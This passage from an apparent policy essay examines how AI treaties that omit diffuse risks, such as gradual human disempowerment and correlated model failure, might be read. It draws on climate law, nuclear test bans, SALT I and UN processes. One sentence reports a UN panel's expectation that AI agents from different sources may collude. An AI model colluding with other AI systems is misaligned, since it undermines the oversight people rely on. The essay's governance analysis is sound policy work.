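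The opinion isn't binding, though courts give such opinions great weight. More importantly, its reasoning relied on an older duty that the treaties had left in place. Arbitrators had held as early as 1941, in a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter, that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious harm in another. No court has recognised a similar customary duty to preserve people's influence over their institutions. If an AI treaty omits gradual disempowerment, judges could follow the 2025 reasoning and still find little in general law that applies to it. Correlated failure is closer to the smelter case, since a faulty model in one country can do measurable damage in another, but applying an environmental duty to software would be a large step.

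### Human rights law as the fallback

Rights groups answer that human rights law already covers AI generally. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines create no new obligations, because states must already restrict practices they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. If so, a treaty that prohibited only social scoring would not give governments permission to use predictive policing.

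The UN human rights office took a similar position in a June 2026 report. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that the report applies the standard of due diligence, under which states must take reasonable steps against harm they could foresee. Researchers have already documented biased and mistaken automated decisions, so a state can't claim that such harm was unforeseeable. A state that can't adequately assess or reduce the risks of an AI system in a sensitive field such as welfare may have to do without it. Another summary, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, adds that states should look for systemic and cumulative harms, and that errors become harder to detect and correct as automated decisions become normal.

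On this reading, human rights law covers some diffuse harms even if an AI treaty omits them. But it mostly protects people from particular wrongs. An automated benefits office could treat every claimant fairly and explain every refusal while its staff forgot how to do the work. The most relevant right is in Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs. According to García Salamanca, the UN report bases a duty of public participation on that article. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, and the UN report proposes no binding way to enforce any of these duties. Human rights law also does little to address the risk created when ten banks share one model.

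### How governments and companies use a signed text

Most international AI texts so far are not legally binding, so leaving a risk out of them matters more politically than legally. There is little direct evidence of a political effect, because hardly any AI agreement is old enough for researchers to compare how governments treated the omitted risks before and after signing.

The climate case offers some indirect evidence. The governments that called the climate treaties the only relevant law were using signed agreements to deny any wider duties. The judges rejected this claim, but only 33 years after the climate convention, and a minister who makes the same claim in parliament may never face a judge. Still, these governments were disputing the extent of their duties on a subject the treaties covered, and it is harder to present a harm as settled when the agreement never mentions it.

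Studies of thresholds show that people adjust their behaviour to a legal limit, but they don't show that the limit changes what people find acceptable. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, for example, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. A company that stops hiring at 49 is avoiding costs, and nobody has to believe that small companies are harmless for it to do so. An AI developer might similarly design a model to fall just short of a prohibition.

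Critics of red lines could also point to how Global Partners Digital defines them. The group separates harms that no safeguard can prevent from those that better design or oversight can reduce. A regulator who took this division seriously would still have much to do to reduce the second kind, but a company that sold software to ministries could cite it to claim that its product was manageable by definition.

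Supporters of red lines usually present them as a beginning. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that countries involved in building AI should "at a minimum" unite around agreed red lines. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reports that he also asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment practices and the fundamental principles of democracy. The headlines of three reports on the speech mentioned neither jobs nor democracy. Raja's headline and Citizen Digital's, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), led with the "existential" threat. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, put red lines first and existential risk second.

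Three headlines are weak evidence, and editors would probably have chosen the most alarming part of any speech. Still, they suggest that leaving a risk out is more likely to reduce the attention it gets than to persuade people that it is acceptable. Officials who must report each year on biological weapons and cyberattacks will hire specialists in those subjects, but it may be nobody's job to notice that clerks no longer read the files.

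### Nuclear tests after 1963

Arms control offers better evidence that limits can move an activity elsewhere. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground nuclear tests. The commonly used counts, which differ slightly between lists, show that testing moved underground.

| | Atmosphere, space or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, before the treaty | 219 | 2 |
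| Soviet Union, after | 0 | 494 |
| United States, before | 215 | a little over 100 |
| United States, after | 0 | about 700 |

Soviet testing didn't slow down, averaging about 16 tests a year from 1949 to 1962 and about 18 a year from 1964 to 1990. The treaty very probably caused much of the move underground, since France and China, which did not join, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States had begun the shift before the treaty, and more than half of its tests in 1962 were underground.

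Leaving out underground tests did not necessarily do harm. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried to agree on a ban on all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspecting the site. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The realistic alternative to a partial ban was no ban, and both countries would have gone on spreading radioactive fallout.

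Leaving out underground tests may still have prolonged them. To win over his military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy promised to keep up an active programme of underground tests. Fallout had also been the main reason for public protest, so governments faced less pressure to end testing once it moved underground. They did not conclude a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. Nobody can show that such a treaty would have come sooner if atmospheric tests had continued.

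### Multiple warheads after SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, one of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States kept to its 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles. But by 1975 it had installed missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its silos, so those silos could deliver 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The Soviet Union first tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1973 and soon deployed them too.

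A cap on launchers makes it more attractive to put extra warheads on each missile, because a country can't add warheads by building more silos. But the cap did not start the competition to build multiple-warhead missiles. The United States began deploying them in 1970, two years before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Putting three warheads on one missile was also cheaper than building three missiles, with or without a treaty.

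Negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads, but each side proposed a version that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal required on-site inspections. The Soviet proposal prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, which the Soviet Union still needed to do and the United States had largely finished. Washington's desire to keep its lead was part of the obstacle, so a better agreement was more conceivable than a total test ban had been in 1963. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple warheads.

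In both cases the omitted activity served the same purpose as the restricted one. Underground tests also improved bombs, and extra warheads also threatened cities. Similarly, the HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals also cooled refrigerators. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would not shift activity toward diffuse risks in this way, because automating a benefits office is no substitute for making a weapon. A limit on the size of training runs might, because a company forbidden to spend €10 billion on a larger model could spend the money on fitting its existing model into more offices, speeding up the automation that the treaty left out. Drafters of such a limit therefore have more reason than drafters of a weapons ban to add a duty concerning automation.

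### When a vague clause is worse than silence

Sceptics reasonably argue that adding a vague clause about a risk can also signal acceptance, because it shows that governments considered the problem and promised nothing. If a treaty asked its members to "endeavour to preserve human influence where appropriate", a government could automate every ministry and still claim to have complied, saying that it had endeavoured and that preserving human influence had not been appropriate.

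The reply has a stronger legal basis than sceptics may realise. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning, a treaty's silence on a subject displaces other duties only if the drafters intended it to. If a clause instead left human oversight "to each Party's discretion", a government could more easily argue that the clause conflicted with a stricter human rights duty and prevailed as the more specific rule. A weak clause could therefore leave citizens with less protection than no clause.

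General wording can still bind states. In the same opinion, the judges found real content in the broad duty to cooperate on climate change. They accepted that states have some discretion over how to cut emissions, but denied that a state could present its effort as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny, because the duty was mandatory, though general. Drafters who can't agree on a specific promise would do better to write a broad duty, or nothing, than a precise-looking clause that lets each government excuse itself.

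### Non-approval clauses, preambles and reviews

Drafters can also deal with the silence directly, at little cost. One way is a clause such as this:

> Nothing in this agreement implies approval of a use of AI that it does not prohibit, and no Party may invoke it to delay or prevent the regulation of such a use.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a provision of this kind. It allows countries that have the death penalty to impose it for the most serious crimes, but adds that nobody may invoke this permission to delay or prevent abolition. The provision denied governments one argument for keeping the death penalty, though it didn't oblige any country to stop executions. In 1989 the UN adopted a separate protocol for states that wanted to promise abolition. For contested risks, the main advantage of such a clause is that governments only have to agree that they haven't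 decided whether something is harmful.

A preamble that names the omitted risks does more to keep attention on them, and judges may use it, as the International Court of Justice used the preambles of the climate treaties. Such a preamble is harder to negotiate because states must first agree that the risk exists. They might reject "gradual disempowerment" but accept "growing dependence of public services on AI". A preamble also achieves little on its own. The preamble of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty declared that the parties sought to end all nuclear tests for all time, and the first article stated that the partial ban did not prejudice a total one, but the parties then carried out well over a thousand tests underground.

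A duty to review the agreement at least makes officials return to the subject, but results vary with the wording. Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol has required governments to reassess their controls at least every four years using expert reports, and they have tightened those controls repeatedly. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property required a review of its rules on patents for plants and animals, which members began in 1999 and have never finished. That provision set a starting date but did not specify who should supply the evidence or what members had to decide.

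An AI agreement could require a report every two years on how much public services depend on AI and which suppliers they share, followed by a recorded decision on whether to add new duties. Together with a clause stating that leaving a risk out does not signal approval, this would address most of the legal concern and part of the political one. It would not stop displacement to unrestricted activities, which depends on what companies and governments gain from them.

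Supporters should check that they have the votes before they formally propose a non-approval clause. Yusuf and Peat explain that courts may consult negotiating records to confirm their reading of a treaty. If those records show that governments considered such a clause and rejected it, a state that wants to treat the treaty's silence as permission will have better evidence than if nobody had proposed one.

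## Agreeing early and adding specific duties later

People who want an early agreement propose that states sign something modest soon, while most institutions can still manage without AI, and add specific duties as the evidence improves. They doubt that governments will be as free to act later as they are now, which would make it riskier to leave a disputed clause to a later review.

### Collingridge's dilemma

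In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argues that governments can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many people and firms depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Governments could still have planned towns around other kinds of transport then, but nobody saw a reason to.

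Even an early warning may not be enough. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. They suspended sales in 1925, after several workers died and health experts objected. A government committee investigated, and sales resumed the next year. Carmakers then designed engines around the fuel, and refiners invested in producing it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

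Dependence on AI could create similar interests. Suppose a tax authority replaces 600 inspectors with an AI system and later wants them back. If it can train 60 a year, replacing them all would take ten years, which is longer than most governments stay in office. The supplier would want to keep its contract, and the finance ministry would already have spent the savings. Doctors could at least measure lead in children's blood. Gradual disempowerment might never cause a disaster that forces a government to reconsider, so the interests in favour of automation could keep growing.

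The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 researchers, describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but it may arrive too late to help. The panel also suggests that AI leaves governments less time than earlier technologies did. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months, though people who try a chatbot don't necessarily come to depend on it.

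Acting early also has a drawback, because legislators tend to regulate the technology they already know. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. If the draft had been a treaty already in force, its members would probably have had to ratify an amendment.

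Early evidence can also mislead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites American data in which employment fell by about 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If so, a treaty that required every country to protect junior office jobs might address a problem that some of them don't have.

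Collingridge did not conclude that governments should restrict new technologies as soon as possible. He preferred decisions that are cheap to correct when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that limiting an AI use now costs 20 in lost savings. Waiting costs nothing unless the use proves harmful, in which case undoing it costs 100. Keeping good records and enough trained staff to take the work back costs 3 now and reduces the later cost to 40. If the use proves harmful with probability $p$, the expected costs are

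$$\text{limit now} = 20, \qquad \text{wait} = 100p, \qquad \text{stay able to reverse} = 3 + 40p$$

When $p$ is 20 per cent, limiting the use and waiting each have an expected loss of 20, while staying able to reverse has an expected loss of 11. Staying able to reverse has the lowest expected loss for any $p$ between 5 and 42.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government might act early without a precise estimate of the risk. The calculation assumes that the government will take the work back when it should.

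### Waiting for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree to much in advance. The United States has no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Middle powers want investment, and many developing countries want access to the technology more than rules for it.

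Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets. In a crisis, governments have to decide quickly, and each finds it harder to veto an agreement. They point out that the Basel III rules followed a financial crisis and that the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety.

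The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They could move this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject the year before. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation for AI. They want governments to have "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that include agreed red lines, and to give safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency before one occurs. Supporters of an early agreement also want much of this preparation. But a signed framework has members, meetings and perhaps a budget, while a draft kept for emergencies may have no one to update it.

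A crisis could plausibly lead to an agreement on correlated failure. One scenario from Wilkinson and colleagues is a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers that affects banking, healthcare and food distribution. But the crisis might have to be severe, since governments did not negotiate a treaty on shared software suppliers after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

Waiting for a crisis could mean waiting indefinitely to act on gradual disempowerment, and a different kind of crisis could draw attention away from it. After Chernobyl, governments wrote rules on accidents, and if an AI agent shut down a power grid, they would probably write rules on controlling agents. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

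### The autonomous weapons talks

Starting early does not guarantee success, even when the subject is fairly specific. Since 2014 governments have held talks on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement did not commit anyone to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on such rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so.

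Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the result. They say armed drones have already struck targets independently in isolated cases, though armies have not deployed them widely. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

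The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The convention is a general treaty from 1980 to which governments attach protocols on particular weapons, the same structure that supporters of a framework want for AI. In 1995 governments added a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Acting early seems to have helped in that case, when states had little to give up because few armies expected blinding lasers to win wars. The leading military powers expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

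The same forum also failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, and in 1997 a group of governments agreed on a ban outside it, without the United States, Russia or China. Governments worried about diffuse risks could use this route for some duties. Thirty countries would not need anyone else's permission to agree to publish how much their own ministries depend on AI. They would find it harder to agree on testing rules for AI suppliers without the countries where those suppliers are based.

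### How a framework could lead to specific duties

A framework convention starts with a shared aim. For public services, the aim might be that hospitals, banks and ministries can keep working when an AI system fails. Governments could accept this without settling how much automation is too much. The convention would also make dependence on AI a common concern, so that one member could later raise another's dependence without seeming to interfere in its domestic affairs.

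A scientific body then decides what to measure. It might specify how ministries should run the yearly test with the AI switched off, so that results from Kenya and Norway are comparable. The body needs members from many countries, because a government can easily dismiss a rival's figures. The monitoring programme for European air pollution did similar work before governments agreed on limits.

Next, governments report their results. Suppose 60 countries each report on 50 critical services, 3,000 in total. The number using the same model rises from 600 (20 per cent) in the first year to 1,050 (35 per cent) in the fourth. Each country may have only a few more services on that model and see nothing alarming in its own figures, but the combined figure gives a review meeting something definite to discuss.

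The meeting can then propose a protocol, for example one that requires extra testing of any model that more than a quarter of the reported services depend on. Members that object can stay in the framework without joining the protocol. Governments can also let a large majority tighten existing rules, so that they don't have to ratify every change. The Montreal Protocol does this for the chemicals it lists.

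This sequence may be too slow for AI. The ozone regime went from a framework to limits in two years, but the tobacco convention's members took nine years to adopt their first protocol, which came into force six years later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which leading AI systems doubled the length of certain software tasks they could complete every four to seven months. If that continued for two years, the systems could complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long. Negotiators could save time by drafting a protocol on shared suppliers alongside the framework, since financial supervisors have already chosen many of the indicators.

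*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and three colleagues, is a proposal of this kind, published in 2024 by the Canadian think tank CIGI. It suggests that states commit themselves to sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making legitimate joint decisions about its future, with more specific commitments set out in protocols. The last aim is relevant to gradual disempowerment because it treats people's say over AI as a proper subject for an agreement. But the proposal concerns global challenges. A government could argue that how it runs its own benefits office is not one of them, and sceptics who consider the matter domestic would agree.

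### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, has already written a binding framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and the convention opened for signature in September 2024.

Each party must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. It must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. These duties come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment than anything in the agreements on acute risks. But if a ministry automates its permits to save money and officials gradually lose their influence, the government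 could claim that the duty on democratic institutions doesn't apply because the ministry didn't intend to undermine democracy. A court or a critical neighbouring country could answer that the provision also protects the effectiveness of institutions, regardless of intent.

The convention's broader duty to manage risk requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must take account of how severe and likely each risk is, repeat the assessment over time, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A government could use these duties to examine how a whole ministry's automation affects citizens, but the convention does not explicitly require it to assess the combined effects of many separate systems.

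National defence falls outside the convention. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party may choose how to address the risks from other private companies. The exemptions therefore cover the armed forces, where the competitive pressure to automate is strongest. Parties also have this choice for most of the firms in which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence.

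The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In the year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen states and the EU signed it, but none ratified it. Each party has two years to submit its first report to a conference of the parties, which can propose amendments or additions to the convention. The convention sets no penalties and creates no scientific body to compare the reports.

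### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has a scientific body and a regular meeting on AI but no treaty. The General Assembly created both in a single 2025 resolution (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the Dialogue as the mechanism for turning the panel's findings into direction for policymakers.

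In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, Shorouk News reports. The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against (AP, 2026). The American delegate said the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Many of America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, discusses diffuse risks at length under other names. It finds that one company has 80 per cent or more of the world market at several stages of the supply chain for advanced AI, such as chip design. The three largest companies reportedly have more than 60 per cent of the market for foundation models that customers access online. Foundation models are large, general models on which developers build many other products, so this figure is directly relevant to correlated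 failure. The panel also expects new systemic risks, including collusion, when AI agents from different sources interact.

Some of the panel's economic findings resemble Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The panel warns that a shift of income from workers to a few companies could leave countries that depend on taxing wages short of money. It describes a modelled scenario in which economic output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from around 60 per cent towards zero, once AI has taken over roughly 80 per cent of tasks. But it also cites estimates that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. Because the forecasts differ so widely, the panel's report can justify collecting data but not any particular limit on automation.

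The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. It also warns of "epistemic erosion", a gradual loss of people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood. It suggests that governments update their national statistics to track AI's effects and that AI developers give them access to the data they need to do so. Both steps would help supply the baseline figures that a later agreement on human influence would need.

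The panel can document evidence and disagreements but cannot recommend policies. This probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept its findings, and it leaves all the decisions to them. At the report's launch, however, Guterres told governments "do not wait," according to UN News (2026). He argued that governments and citizens will lose influence over the results if AI keeps advancing before states agree on common rules.

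Days later, on 6 and 7 July, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), they discussed the risks of the United States and China pulling further ahead of everyone else in technology. For a government that can't inspect the models its hospitals use, dependence on a few suppliers is already a concern. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on governing AI before. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, with a new report from the panel, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

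### Bridgetown and the UN committee vote

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said power was moving from states to a few companies and people.

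That description is close to a diffuse structural risk, but the proposed remedy mostly concerns the models themselves. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* lists common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced systems. Passing every test could help a company gain power faster, because more governments would trust its products. Independent oversight might still restrain the company, depending on what the overseers are allowed to examine.

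The framework would also not be a framework convention. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described it as a structure that countries can use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Many countries need such institutions. Gill cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If a shared model failed in both groups at once, most low-income countries would have no team to investigate.

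Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Mottley wanted something more specific. She said governments should be able to switch off the AI they buy, and should make this a condition of purchase. A small country could obtain such a right by contract, particularly if it bought jointly with its neighbours. But the right is useful only if the country has staff who can take over the work, because a government that has dismissed them might never dare to switch the AI off.

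The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the declaration names no donors. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will inherit the one-year timetable.

States are divided over the next steps, as a UN vote that week showed. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release of 25 November, reports that the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

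Russia had introduced the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to the Russian outlet CNews, the draft stresses the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Guterres similarly told the Security Council on 24 November that the concentration of power in a handful of countries and companies was worrisome, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

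The vote is a poor measure of how many states oppose action on concentration. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before states had discussed the substance. Britain said the draft lacked consensus, and the United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Many of these countries had supported the same panel in February. Still, rivals have more to argue about when the subject is broad, and many governments may share a worry but find it hard to endorse once one of them adopts it as a cause.

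### When a framework replaces action

Critics fear that governments will treat meetings, reports and declarations as a substitute for limits. The climate convention partly supports this fear, since global emissions rose for decades while its members met every year. The autonomous weapons talks support it more strongly, because the same governments that keep the discussion going are developing the weapons. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi would probably fail to produce a meaningful agreement on governance, partly because it was too crowded. Wilkinson and colleagues worry that recent laws and voluntary codes merely document the deadlock between states.

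Participation also takes money and staff time. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue. An official who spends the year preparing for meetings in Geneva and New York has less time to find out which AI suppliers their own country's hospitals depend on.

How much harm a weak framework does depends on what would happen without it. If the states that matter would refuse any binding limit, the framework displaces little and may produce data that is useful later. But if 30 governments were ready to adopt real duties among themselves and held back to keep the other 160 involved, the framework would have made things worse. Such groups exist. According to HeadTopics, 32 states and the European Commission support a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models, though supporting a call is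 much easier than accepting a duty.

Supporters of a framework have to assume that later action is likely enough to justify leaving specific duties until later, as the earlier example of the three policies shows. Suppose again that an AI use has a 20 per cent chance of proving harmful, but that the government then has only an even chance of reversing it, and that failing to reverse it costs 150. The expected cost of the flexible policy, which keeps the use reversible, rises from 11 to 22. That is still below the expected cost of waiting, now 25, but above the 20 for limiting the use at the start. With these numbers, the flexible policy is better than an early limit only if the chance of later action is above about 59 per cent.

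A framework should therefore make later action more likely. A fixed review date helps, and so does letting a large majority decide, which the autonomous weapons talks do not allow. Governments could also agree on a trigger in advance. For example, if more than a third of the offices tested in a given year could not do half their normal work without AI, members would have to meet within six months and vote on a protocol. Officials would then have a reason to act without waiting for a disaster. Governments would have an incentive to choose easy tests, so the scientific body would need to design the tests and send observers.

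Some agreements press their members to finish negotiating by setting a date on which the agreement will otherwise expire. A 2022 World Trade Organization agreement on fishing subsidies will end if members don't adopt fuller rules within four years of its entry into force, unless they decide to keep it. For AI this could backfire, because a government that disliked reporting could escape it by stalling. A default that adds a duty would be safer. If members failed to agree on a protocol by the deadline, the framework could require each of them to keep enough trained staff to run its most important services without AI until they did agree. Governments that expect to block a protocol would resist such a clause when negotiating the framework, but they would have to object before their own ministries came to depend on AI.
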